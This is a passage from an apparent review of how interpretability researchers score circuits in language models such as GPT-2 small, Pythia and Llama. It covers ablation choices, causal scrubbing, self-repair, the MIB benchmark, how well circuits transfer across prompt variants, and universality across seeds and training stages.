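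A circuit that does no better than the fully ablated model scores 0%, and one that matches the full model scores 100%. Scores can go above 100%. For example, a circuit that leaves out the negative name movers, which lower the right name's score, may have a larger gap than the full model. A circuit that scores 120% does the task better than the model, so it is a worse description of the model than one that scores 100%. The same ratio, computed on a model's general ability to predict text, is called loss recovered.

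### Completeness and minimality

A faithful circuit can still leave out parts that the model uses. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a model that has two identical routes to an answer, either of which is enough. A circuit with only one route would be perfectly faithful but describe only half of what the model does.

They therefore added two tests. For completeness, the researcher removes the same parts from the circuit and from the full model and checks that the two still behave alike. If F is the average gap, M the model and C the circuit, then

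|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

should be small for every set K of parts of the circuit. The one-route circuit fails when K is the whole route, because the circuit then has nothing left while the model still has its other route. For minimality, every part must make a difference, at least once some set of other parts is gone.

| Proposed circuit | Faithful | Complete | Minimal |
|---|---|---|---|
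| One route | Yes | No | Yes |
| Both routes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The whole model, including unrelated parts | Yes | Yes | No |

A circuit of 26 heads has too many sets K to check them all, so Wang and colleagues sampled them. When they removed random sets, or whole groups such as the name movers, the circuit and the model stayed close. When they searched for the most damaging sets, they found some that separated the two by up to 3.09, or 87% of the original gap. Most of these sets mixed heads from several groups, and the researchers couldn't explain them.

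They also built a simpler circuit without the backup and negative name movers. Its average gap was within 0.1 of the full model's, while the 26-head circuit's was off by 0.46, so by faithfulness alone the simpler circuit was at least as good. But when they removed random sets or whole groups of heads from both the simpler circuit and the full model, the model kept working where the circuit failed, which showed that the circuit was incomplete.

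All 26 heads passed the minimality test, though some changed the gap by only about 1%. Other published circuits have more unnecessary parts. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* examines six circuits, and two of them approximated the model about as well after 20% of their connections were removed. The minimality test checks for unnecessary parts but doesn't measure the length of the explanation. Surprise accounting counts, in bits, both the length of the explanation and what it leaves unexplained.

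### What the ablation removes

Suppose the output of one attention head in GPT-2 small encodes both that the next word is a name and that the name is "Mary". Replacing the output with zeros removes both facts. Replacing it with an average over similar sentences about other people removes "Mary" but keeps the fact that a name comes next. Resampling, which uses the head's output from just one of those sentences, also keeps that fact but replaces "Mary" with a specific wrong name.

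Testing a circuit with zeros, rather than with averages or resampled values, therefore requires it to include the parts that determine that the next word should be a name. Zeros can also disrupt the model in ways unrelated to the task, because later parts may rely on a head's average output. Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results, so they used averages instead.

The score also depends on which text is used for the average. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences from the same template, which preserves everything those sentences have in common. Gao and colleagues, in their work on weight-sparse models, averaged over all the pretraining text. Their circuits therefore had to supply much more of the computation, so a score of 90% is harder to get on their test than on Wang's.

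Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, measured how much these choices matter. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had used the same procedure. They then rescored the indirect-object circuit in several ways:

- When they ablated individual connections instead of whole heads, the score rose substantially. With the circuit's own token positions, the median was well over 100%, although this version best matches what Wang and colleagues had proposed.
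- When they resampled instead of averaging, the score fell, though for individual connections the difference wasn't statistically significant.
- When they ignored token positions and kept each head active throughout the sentence or not at all, the score fell.
- When they averaged over more sentences, the score rose steadily.

Miller and colleagues argue that a different procedure might have led Wang and colleagues to a different circuit, and so to a different account of the algorithm. They show how this can happen in a tiny transformer compiled from a program, for which the right answer is known. The program reports what proportion of the characters so far are the letter x. One connection in the network carries only the positions of the characters, which are the same for every input. Resampling preserves this information and zeros destroy it, so the connection belongs in the circuit only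 when zeros are used. An earlier study had scored three discovery algorithms that relied on resampling against the circuit for zeros, and they appeared to make mistakes. All three found the circuit perfectly when they were adjusted to work on connections and scored against the circuit for resampling.

More recent work has found equally large effects. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, scored the 26-head circuit at 96% with averages, 64% with resampling, and 91% with constants chosen to do the least harm. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, examined the common shortcut of keeping all the connections leaving a head when a discovery algorithm selects one of them. In a copying task, this raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. The study also found that repeated searches returned different circuits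 that did the same job.

There is often no single correct choice of which information to remove, since a researcher may or may not want to explain how the model predicts that the next word should be a name. But two scores are comparable only if the researchers removed the same information for both.

### What an average hides

A circuit can match the model on average while being wrong on every prompt. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the full model's gap is 4 on one prompt and 1 on another, while the circuit's is 3 and 2. Both average 2.5, so the circuit scores 100%. If we instead calculate a percentage for each prompt, we get 75% and 200%, which average to 137.5%. Neither score shows that the circuit's gap was too small on one prompt and too large on the other.

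Miller and colleagues found that the indirect-object circuit's score varied widely from prompt to prompt, with a few extreme values in the tens of thousands of percent. The score was also higher when the repeated name came first in the sentence. They recommend reporting the worst cases along with the average.

Zhang and colleagues separated the prompts that GPT-2 small gets right from those it gets wrong. They tested the 26-head circuit and three circuits found by algorithms, replacing everything outside each circuit with averages. The circuits gave the model's answer on 97% to 99.5% of the prompts it gets right, but on only 11% to 42% of those it gets wrong. GPT-2 small gets fewer than one in a hundred of these prompts wrong, so the failures barely affect an overall average, and a circuit that always named the right person would score very well without explaining any of the mistakes.

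Some of the difference arises because models tend to make mistakes when two answers are nearly tied, and small inaccuracies in a circuit can then change the result. When Zhang and colleagues compared errors with equally close correct answers, the difference shrank on several science-question tests but persisted for indirect objects. For indirect objects, they found that adding 63 heads at particular token positions to Wang's circuit raised its agreement on errors from 14% to 75%, while agreement on correct answers fell by less than half a percentage point. The omitted heads therefore account for much of the model's mistakes. This matters for safety work, where people usually want to explain something the model did wrong.

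Choosing among candidate circuits by faithfulness score may also lead to the wrong one. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of circuits of the same size that automatic methods had found for four language tasks. They scored each circuit on how closely its output probabilities matched the model's. They then tested it on new prompts, measuring how often it gave the model's answer or, in one task, a valid answer. The circuit with the better faithfulness score did worse on this second test in 13% to 24% of pairs, depending on the method.

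They attribute this partly to the ablation. The parts that remain receive inputs unlike those they get in the intact model, and some circuits happen to perform better than others on such inputs. Restoring selected signals from the intact model reversed 96 of 100 misrankings that the researchers had picked for this test. But their second test also ablates the rest of the model, by resampling, so it can't identify the true mechanism either. The study shows that two reasonable scores often disagree about which circuit is better.

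### Causal scrubbing

An ordinary faithfulness score tests whether the right parts are in the circuit, but not what the researcher says those parts do. Wang's 26 heads would score 87% even if every description of them were wrong. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) presents a method that also tests the descriptions.

Suppose a model receives three numbers and must report whether either of the first two is above 3. A researcher proposes that part A checks the first number, part B checks the second, and part D combines the two results. Part C and the third number don't matter. Causal scrubbing tests this proposal as follows:

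1. Pick a random input, such as (5, 6, 7), for which the answer is yes.
2. Start near the output, with part D. If D only records whether the answer is yes or no, its activation from any other "yes" input should work just as well. Pick one, such as (8, 0, 4).
3. Work backwards to the parts that feed D. For A, pick another input that agrees with (8, 0, 4) about whether the first number is above 3, such as (9, 1, 2). For B, pick one that agrees about the second number, such as (7, 2, 6). For C, pick any input at all.
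4. Treat the inputs to each part in the same way. A gets its first number from (9, 1, 2), but its other numbers come from a random input, because A is not supposed to use them.
5. Run the model on this patchwork and record how well it does. Repeat many times and compare the average with the intact model's.

If the proposal is right, these swaps shouldn't affect performance. But suppose A passes on the number itself, and the model's answer depends on how large it is. An ordinary faithfulness test would miss this, because A is inside the circuit and runs normally on the real input. Causal scrubbing gives the model a 9 instead of a 5, so the output changes and the proposal's score falls. The method makes every swap that the proposal permits, so a vague or mistaken description of any part can lower the score.

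Redwood Research resamples because people who say a part doesn't matter usually mean that it carries no relevant information. They rarely mean that the part could be deleted without consequences, which is closer to what replacing it with zeros tests.

Redwood Research acknowledges that the method can pass an incorrect proposal, because it only checks which inputs a part treats as equivalent. The method can also take too much computation. Miller and colleagues point out that it follows each path through the network separately, and the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers. Redwood Research tried the method on a small transformer that checks whether brackets balance and on a two-layer model with no MLPs.

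### Self-repair

All of these tests can mislead when other parts of the network compensate for an ablated part, as the backup heads in GPT-2 small do for the name mover heads. Researchers call this self-repair or the Hydra effect.

Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, compare it to a standard puzzle in the philosophy of causation. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it if she hadn't thrown. The outcome would therefore have been the same without Suzy's throw, even though her throw broke the bottle.

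Ablation measures the same thing for a component and can mislead in the same way. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated groups of heads in GPT-2 small, the main name movers had an effect of 0.14 and the backups 0.74, which would suggest that the backups contribute more. The researchers then repeated the ablation while holding later components at their normal values, so that those components couldn't compensate. The effect was now 1.16 for the main name movers and 0.60 for the backups.

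This correction doesn't always help. In an automatic search for circuits, holding all the later heads fixed made the results worse on GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1-8B. On Qwen3-1.7B, it improved one of three measures and worsened the other two. The paper has no general account of when the correction helps.

Self-repair also means that testing a circuit by keeping only it and testing it by removing it can lead to different conclusions. A circuit may be able to do the task alone, yet removing it may do little harm because backup components take over. A large effect from removal is also ambiguous, since the removed parts may serve many tasks. Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore subtract the average damage to other tasks from the damage to the chosen one. They tested five tasks on Qwen3-1.7B. For four of them, removing the circuit found by one popular method disabled the task about as well as removing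 any other method's circuit. But for three of the five, the adjusted score was negative because the removal harmed the other tasks more on average.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Circuits can be scored in many ways, so researchers could easily make a new method look good by choosing a score that favours it. Mueller and colleagues created the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) to compare methods using the same prompts, replacement inputs and scoring. They also kept a private test set.

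MIB uses four tasks: identifying indirect objects, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and school science questions from a test called ARC. Researchers had studied the first two extensively, and Mueller and colleagues chose the other two because they had received little or no such study. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 (0.5 billion parameters), Gemma-2 (2 billion) and Llama-3.1 (8 billion). For each task, the main comparisons use only the models that can do it reasonably well.

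#### Finding circuits

One half of the benchmark tests methods for finding circuits. Each method ranks the connections in a model by importance. Mueller and colleagues use the ranking to build circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them, and plot faithfulness against size. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under this curve, and is higher when the circuits do the task well. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 100%. Any difference from the full model increases it, so 0 is the best score.

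Testing every connection by ablation takes too long in a large model. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes. A refined version, with integrated gradients, repeats the estimate at several points between two inputs. The refined version did best on average. These are the CMD scores for Llama-3.1, where lower is better:

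| Task | Random ranking | Attribution patching | With integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects | 0.74 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Arithmetic | 0.75 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Multiple choice | 0.74 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Science questions, easy | 0.74 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Science questions, hard | 0.74 | 0.18 | 0.22 |

The methods did best on the two tasks that researchers had already studied most. Even on those tasks, a score near zero doesn't mean that a method works well for small circuits. Vaidyanathan and colleagues point out that the area gives circuits containing 1% to 2% of the model the same weight as circuits containing 50% to 51%, where almost any ranking succeeds. A method could fail completely on every circuit smaller than 1% of the model and still get a CMD of about 0.01. A circuit here is also only a list of connections, without an explanation of what they do.

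Mueller and colleagues also trained a small model to contain a known circuit, to check the rankings against it. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, the overall winner scored 0.71 and a close relative scored 0.81. Ablating each connection directly scored only 0.28, although it should be the most accurate way to measure individual effects. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they ran it on too few examples, and that the effect of ablating one connection may poorly predict the effect of ablating several together. Self-repair would cause this second problem.

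#### Finding variables

The other half of the benchmark tests whether a method can find where a model stores a particular quantity. For example, someone who adds 17 and 25 by hand carries a 1. If a model does the same, replacing that 1 with the 0 carried in 30 + 47 should change its answer from 42 to 32. The score is the percentage of such swaps that have the predicted effect.

The best method, distributed alignment search, looks for directions in the activations that make these predictions correct. On multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1, it found the answer with 94% accuracy on average across layers. For the carried digit, its accuracy was 54% in Llama-3.1, and in Gemma-2 no method did better than chance. Mueller and colleagues note that these models may not carry digits, so a low score could mean that the method failed or that the hypothesis was wrong.

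Features from sparse autoencoders did no better than the plain numbers in the activation vector. For the carried digit in Llama-3.1, the features averaged 38% and the plain numbers averaged 47%. This is a poor result for the most popular way of dividing a model into parts, at least when researchers already know which quantity they want to find.

#### Later results

Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report on a competition based on MIB in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*. One team combined four circuit-finding methods and raised the CPR for indirect objects in GPT-2 small from 1.85, the score of MIB's overall winner, to 2.43. Any CPR above 1 means that the circuits outperformed the model on average, which may help someone find the parts that support a task but isn't a better explanation of the model. Another team got some of the best CMD scores, including 0.01 for indirect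 objects in Qwen-2.5, but scored 0.45 on multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1, where plain attribution patching had scored 0.09. Arad and colleagues conclude that there was no clear winner.

In the search for variables, a new method raised accuracy in Llama-3.1 from 58% to 70% for the country a city belongs to, but didn't improve it for the carried digit. Arad and colleagues warn that flexible methods like those in the competition can learn to produce a variable that the model doesn't use.

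*Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) introduced a method that scored about as well as the gradient-based ones. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested their own method and a recent rival on twelve combinations of model and task from MIB. The rival had the higher CPR, mostly because its circuits outperformed the model. But on a scale based on CMD, where a perfect total would be 12, their own method scored 9.1 and the rival 1.0.

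### When every method scores zero

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao (2025) argues that the field could use far stricter tests than it does. He writes that the strongest metrics give "a score of precisely zero for all extant interp techniques". One demanding test would replace a feature's activations with those predicted from a written explanation of the feature, and check that the model still performs as well. Another would require a whole circuit to pass causal scrubbing with no loss of performance. Gao, the first author of the work on weight-sparse models, says that even its circuits, which were tested with averages over pretraining text, fall short of full causal scrubbing.

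Gao thinks the zeros show that researchers have plenty of room to measure progress, by moving to stricter tests as their methods improve. He compares this with research on AI capabilities, which advanced quickly without a precise definition of general intelligence. He sees the obstacle as partly social, because a result that passes a harder test may look no more impressive than an older one that passed an easier test, which leaves researchers little incentive to do the extra work. He wants the field to value rigour more.

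One reader replied that self-repair and negative heads had made them less hopeful about getting robust answers this way. Gao's plan also has a practical difficulty. If every method scores zero on a test, researchers can't tell which is closest to succeeding, so for now they have to rely on weaker tests. Gao grants that these have flaws but doesn't think the flaws are what holds the field back. The misrankings that Geng and colleagues reported ten months later are a reason to doubt that, because a researcher who changes a circuit to raise its faithfulness score may sometimes make it worse.

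## Experiments that change the prompts

Researchers usually score a circuit on new prompts of the same form as those they used to find it. A high score therefore doesn't show whether the model still uses that circuit when the names come in a different order or the sentence mentions a third person. Several teams have tested this by changing the prompts while keeping the model fixed. Some conclude that a single task can involve several mechanisms, while others conclude that different-looking circuits can be the same mechanism.

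### Indirect objects with both names repeated

Because GPT-2 small finds the indirect object largely by detecting the repeated name, it makes more mistakes when both names repeat, as Wang and colleagues found. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested the 26-head circuit on such sentences. They took sentences in which John gives Mary a drink and inserted "Mary was happy" before the giving, or inserted two sentences about Mary. They then compared how far the model and the circuit each scored the right name above the wrong one:

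| Prompts | Model's gap | Circuit's gap | Circuit as a share of model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.48 | 3.12 | 90% |
| "Mary" twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 129% |
| "Mary" three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 259% |

The extra mentions made the model much less confident, but the circuit still gave the right name almost every time, so its accuracy alone would have suggested that it generalised extremely well. Nainani and colleagues traced this to the way researchers test circuits. The original circuit connects the second "John" to the heads that detect repetition, but it has no such connection for a second "Mary", because the original prompts mentioned Mary only once. The test replaces everything outside the circuit with averages, so these heads get no information that "Mary" repeats too. The circuit therefore suppresses "John", which happens to be correct. In the intact model, one of the main suppressing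 heads attends about equally to both repeated names.

To find out how the model handles these sentences, Nainani and colleagues repeated the original search on the new prompts and found the same 26 heads. The circuit for two Marys had 10 connections beyond the original 110, and the one for three Marys had 20. These circuits reproduced 77% and 78% of the model's gap, respectively. Nainani and colleagues see this as strong evidence that the model reuses one circuit. They only partly explain what determines which repeated name the model suppresses, though they found an early head that attends mostly to whichever name came first.

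Later work found that name order matters in the original task too. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, traced a separate circuit for each prompt by looking for the signals that made each head attend where it did. In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two groups according to which name came first. When the correct name comes second, as in "Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads mark "Kelly" as the second item in a pair, and one of the name movers attends to "Kelly" because of that mark. When the correct name comes first, the same name mover relies on more general cues about sentence structure. A head can therefore play the same role in two circuits while different computations direct its attention, which a list of heads wouldn't show. In Pythia-160M, another small model, the circuits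 grouped by wording instead. A language model wrote the descriptions of the signals, and Franco and colleagues call these descriptions suggestive.

*Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024) searched for worst cases and found that even on sentences from the original templates, the circuit's output could be very different from the model's, particularly in romantic contexts.

### Arithmetic by many partial rules

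A model could plausibly use a single mechanism for arithmetic, because people can do any sum with one procedure. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four language models complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =". In Llama-3-8B, a few attention heads bring the numbers and the operator to the last position, where MLPs in the second half of the model produce the answer. This circuit was 96% faithful on average across addition, subtraction, multiplication and division.

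Nikankin and colleagues then looked inside the MLPs and found a "bag of heuristics" rather than a general procedure. Many neurons respond to a simple pattern in the numbers and slightly raise the scores of answers that fit it. For example, one is active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of numbers in that range. If another neuron raised the scores of answers ending in 8 (an invented example), the two together would favour 158, 168 and 178, and other neurons could decide between them. The researchers matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one type of heuristic. About 45% of the important neurons for each operation were important only for that operation, so they analysed the four operations as separate circuits at the level of neurons.

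Two subtractions can also depend on different rules, even though the same heads and MLPs take part in both. If Llama-3.1 also adds by combining partial rules, that may be why methods in the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark had so much trouble finding a carried digit in it. Earlier work had found that models combine several mechanisms to recall facts, and later work reported competing mechanisms for closing brackets in code.

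### Thirty-two variants of four tasks

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, first tested whether the usual search would reveal that a set of prompts involves more than one mechanism. They mixed addition prompts with an entity-binding task, in which the model reads a list of objects and their boxes and must name the object in a given box. In Llama-3.1-8B, the addition circuit scored −0.17 on entity binding and the entity-binding circuit scored 0.12 on addition, where a score of 1 means the circuit matches the full model. But a single circuit found on the mixture scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding, at least as high as each separate circuit on its own task. Of the single circuit's connections, 28% were in both separate circuits, 15% were only in the addition circuit and 55% were only in the entity-binding circuit,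 so a faithful circuit can combine two mechanisms.

They then looked for the same problem within tasks. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks: indirect objects, entity binding, addition, and completing a repeated sequence. The variants changed the complexity, the syntax or the subject matter, for example by adding a third person or replacing names with letters. For each variant, they used 600 prompts to find a circuit made up of the top 5% of the model's connections, then tested that circuit on 200 other prompts. The models were GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, each used only on tasks it could do reasonably well.

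To compare two variants, the researchers tested each variant's circuit on the other's prompts. They counted a transfer as failed if the transferred circuit scored lower on those prompts than the variant's own circuit by more than the estimated noise.

| Task | Pairs | Both ways | One way only | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects | 21 | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 101 | 28 | 70 | 3 |
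| Addition | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 136 | 43 | 86 | 7 |

About three-quarters of the pairs came from entity binding, so the total mostly reflects that task and isn't an estimate of how often circuits transfer in general. The differences between tasks are more informative. Sequence-completion circuits always transferred both ways, but indirect-object circuits rarely did.

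A one-way transfer can mean that one mechanism contains the other. In Llama-3.1, a circuit found on sums of three numbers also worked for sums of two, but the circuit for two didn't work for three. We'd expect this if adding three numbers uses everything that adding two does and something more. A one-way transfer can also mean that two different mechanisms share some parts, and the shared parts happen to be enough for one of the variants. We can't tell these cases apart from the transfer scores alone.

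Rai and colleagues also measured overlap, the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. Median overlap was 0.45 for pairs that failed to transfer either way, 0.55 for pairs that transferred one way and 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, so it didn't distinguish one-way from two-way transfer.

Some differences were gradual. In Qwen2.5, the circuit for retrieving the first object in a list scored 0.93 on its own prompts but only 0.27 when the model had to retrieve the eighth. Circuits for neighbouring positions had overlaps of 0.60 to 0.76, while those for the first and eighth had an overlap of 0.41. Transfer also weakened with distance. It is hard to count the mechanisms because no obvious boundary separates one from the next.

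### Seventy-five circuits for copying

Bayat Makou and colleagues made a much smaller change to the prompts. In their main task, which is to copy a word, the model reads five random words, a target word, ten other words and then the first five again, and must predict the target. They changed only how common the words were in the training data, and matched the words for length and capitalisation. They used four frequency bands and a mixed control, and searched for a circuit three times in each condition with ACDC, an algorithm that removes connections whose ablation barely changes the output. Across five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, this gave 75 circuits.

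Most of the circuits' apparent specialisation came from variation in the search. Circuits for different bands had average overlaps of 0.37 to 0.76, depending on the model, and in the four larger models the circuits for rarer words were bigger. But repeated searches within one band also gave different circuits, with overlaps only 0.01 to 0.03 higher than those between bands.

The researchers then tested whether the differences mattered. They began with the connections common to all five conditions and added others from one band's circuit. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on that band and 73 on the others. Across the five models, the gain on the other bands was 81% to 97% of the gain on the band that supplied the connections. In every model above 70 million parameters, the connections found in at least three of the five conditions alone recovered almost all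 of the full circuits' accuracy.

They also swapped activations between prompts from different bands. If a model represents the answer in the same way for rare and common words, it should predict the other prompt's target after the swap. The four larger models did so at least 94% of the time, and swaps between bands worked as well as swaps within a band.

To check that these tests could detect two mechanisms, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers on a task with two known routes to an answer. With one cue, the model had to copy a word from the prompt, and with another, it had to use a memorised table. In the six models where ablation confirmed that the routes used different parts, the parts specific to one route gave no benefit on the other, and overlap fell to 0.21. A partial replication on subject–verb agreement gave results like those for copying, except that one of the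 five models showed a small advantage of 1.9 percentage points for circuits tested on their own band.

The evidence that copying uses one mechanism across word frequencies is therefore strong at the level of connections between heads and MLPs. But the circuits don't distinguish token positions or the features a connection carries, so specialisation in either, like the change of signals that Franco and colleagues found, could have gone unnoticed.

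### When two circuits are the same mechanism

The two studies mostly don't conflict, because they changed the prompts in different ways. Copying a rare word requires the same steps as copying a common one, but adding a person or a third number changes the computation required. The results agree where the tasks are similar. Sequence completion is also a form of copying, and all nine of Rai and colleagues' sequence-completion pairs transferred both ways.

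The two papers apply different standards to partial transfer. In the largest Pythia model, circuits found on the two rarer bands were 92% accurate on the two more common bands, but circuits found on the more common bands were only 72% accurate on the rarer ones. Under Rai and colleagues' rule, this would probably count as a one-way transfer, and so as a sign of different mechanisms. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute it to circuit size, since the larger circuits contain most of what the smaller ones need. The results for subject–verb agreement support this explanation, because circuits for rarer words weren't consistently larger there and the asymmetry mostly reversed. Size can't explain Rai and colleagues' one-way transfers in the same way, because all of their circuits kept the same share of connections. But their evidence comes from faithfulness and overlap, and the activation swaps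 are a more direct test of whether two computations are interchangeable.

Neither study supports using overlap to decide the question, and a third gives a stronger reason not to. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) kept the indirect-object prompts the same and searched GPT-2 for a second circuit, penalizing connections reused from the first. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections but shared only 96, an overlap of 4.1%. Each produced the right name every time with all other connections set to zero. Chen and colleagues conclude that a task has many valid circuits and that researchers shouldn't call any one of them *the* mechanism.

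That result shows that very different subsets of a model can do a task, but it doesn't show that the intact model runs two independent mechanisms. When the researchers removed either circuit, the model chose the right name only about 46% of the time, even though almost all of the other circuit remained. The search also optimised each circuit to succeed with the rest of the model switched off, which is an unusual condition.

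Different parts can therefore do the same job, and the same head can respond to different signals. Transfer in both directions is better evidence of a shared mechanism than overlap is, but Nainani and colleagues' results on prompts with extra Marys show that even a successful transfer can be an artefact of the ablation. The most convincing evidence would combine transfer with swaps of the intermediate values that, according to the explanation, the two cases share.

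### A search procedure for new behaviours

Researchers might not have to start every search from scratch, even if each group of prompts needs its own circuit. *MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train a small network, called a policy, to decide which connections to remove from GPT-2 small. For each behaviour, an attribution method first reduces the model's roughly 32,000 connections to the 3,000 that seem most important. At each step, the policy removes up to 30 of these, or all those leaving one component, and then receives the new faithfulness score. The reward is higher for smaller circuits but falls sharply if faithfulness drops below a target.

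Khadka trained one policy on twelve behaviours: four variants each of identifying indirect objects, choosing a later year and completing the documentation of a Python function. He then froze the policy and applied it to seven new behaviours, including predicting pronouns, acronyms and capital cities. On a scale where 1 means the circuit's predictions match the model's, it scored 0.997 for pronouns but only 0.83 for a simple syllogism. After brief extra training on each behaviour, the scores ranged from 0.89 to 0.995.

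The policy produced a different circuit for each behaviour, so it had transferred a skill at pruning rather than a particular circuit. The earlier training helped. Policies trained from scratch on the new behaviours returned circuits 1.3 to 3.3 times larger, even though they were trained for more than twice as long as the extra training.

A fresh search with ACDC usually gave a better result than the policy, finding smaller circuits at a faithfulness of about 0.9 or more for nine of the ten behaviours compared. For pronouns, ACDC needed 67 connections and the policy needed 390. The exception was capital cities, where ACDC reached a faithfulness of only 0.72 and the policy reached 0.89. Applying the policy took about 2,500 runs of GPT-2 per behaviour, compared with 3,400 to 20,000 for ACDC. But the extra training added about 40,000 runs for each new behaviour, and the original training took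 about 600,000, so Khadka claims no overall reduction in runs.

The initial filter also does much of the selection of connections and limits what the policy can find. Khadka left out induction because a faithful circuit would have required a starting set of about 16,000 connections, too many for the policy to handle. People still have to interpret the results.

### Whether a task is one behaviour

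People group prompts under one task name because they seem alike, but the model may process them in different ways. Treating copying as one behaviour has held up well in the models tested. But for entity binding, a claim about "the circuit" needs to specify at least which item in the list the model must retrieve.

The answer also depends on the level of description. Addition circuits made of whole heads and MLPs transferred fairly well between variants, even though individual neurons apply many separate rules. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, found a similar pattern across six tasks and five models. Circuits made of heads and MLPs were consistent within a task but not specific to it, since removing another task's circuit reduced accuracy about as much as removing the task's own. Circuits made of neurons were more specific but much less consistent within a task.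 A circuit made of heads and MLPs can therefore make a task look like one behaviour partly because those components also do many other things.

A method for explaining any behaviour would thus have to identify which prompts belong together, and researchers can't measure its coverage just by counting tasks. Rai and colleagues tried to automate the grouping by sorting prompts according to which connections seemed to matter for each one, then finding a circuit for each group. Their method separated different tasks cleanly and largely separated the seven pairs of variants whose circuits had failed to transfer in either direction. For the other pairs, its groups weren't consistently more distinct than random ones. In these tests on variants of the same task, the researchers also gave the method the number of variants, which nobody would know for an unfamiliar behaviour.

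## Experiments that change the model

A circuit that works on every version of a task may still exist only in the model where researchers found it. To find out, they can keep the task the same and change the model. The smallest change is to retrain the same design from different random starting weights, and researchers call each run a seed. They can also compare stages of one training run, models of different sizes, or different families, such as GPT-2 and Pythia. So far, a part's function has carried over between models more reliably than its location.

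### The universality hypothesis

In 2020 Olah and colleagues, who were studying image models, proposed that different networks learn the same features and circuits. An early test by Zhong and colleagues in 2023 seemed to contradict this. They trained networks on modular addition, which wraps round like the hours on a clock (with 12 hours, 9 + 5 = 2), and reported that networks trained on exactly the same data had learned quite different circuits. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) disputes this, reporting that the activations of all these networks form the same class of curved shapes, so they no longer count as a counterexample. Whether two networks look alike can therefore depend on how researchers describe them.

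*What, Where, and How* (2026) lists other early evidence for universality. In 2024, for example, Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that recur across training runs of GPT-2. The same year, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which predicts that models converge on a shared representation of reality as they grow.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, distinguishes this strong form of universality from a weak one, in which similar heads, features and circuits recur across models but the details depend on the model family and the task. If only the weak form holds, even a complete account of one model might not explain another.

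### Other seeds and later stages of training

Trott divides universality into five kinds of match between models, which researchers can test separately. He tried this on heads that attend to the previous token, which form the first half of an induction circuit. The table gives an example of each kind of claim and his findings.

| What matches | Example of a claim | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Function | Every model has heads that do this job | Heads with this attention pattern appeared, but their effect on predictions wasn't tested |
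| Position | They sit at a similar depth | Varied |
| Development | They emerge at a similar point in training | Very consistent |
| Relations | They feed induction heads in later layers | Not tested |
| Configuration | Their weights lie in a similar region of weight space | Not tested |

Trott used nine seeds of each of four Pythia models, with 14 million to 410 million parameters. At 16 points in training, he gave each model sentences from short stories and measured how much each head attended to the preceding token. In all four sizes, heads that specialised in this emerged after about 1,000 training steps, or roughly 2 billion tokens. He then plotted the strongest head's attention over training. The curves had an average correlation of 0.99 between seeds of the same model and 0.95 between models of different sizes. Larger models developed these heads slightly earlier.

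The heads' location was harder to predict. In the smallest model, they formed in layer 3 in some seeds and layer 4 in others. Trott chose a very simple kind of head, reasoning that if findings generalise at all, they should do so here.

Heads can also change function within a single training run. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) followed Pythia models through 300 billion tokens of training. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head became a name mover after 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at 30 billion. When heads lost a function like this, others took it on, and the model could still do the task.

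To find out whether the algorithm had changed too, Tigges and colleagues used path patching to measure each step of the indirect-object circuit. For example, they measured the S-inhibition heads' share of the total effect on the name movers from all the heads that could influence them. These shares were generally above 50% and stayed fairly stable as individual heads joined and left the circuit. A description of the steps would therefore have stayed accurate during training even as a list of head numbers went out of date.

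### Translating activations between models

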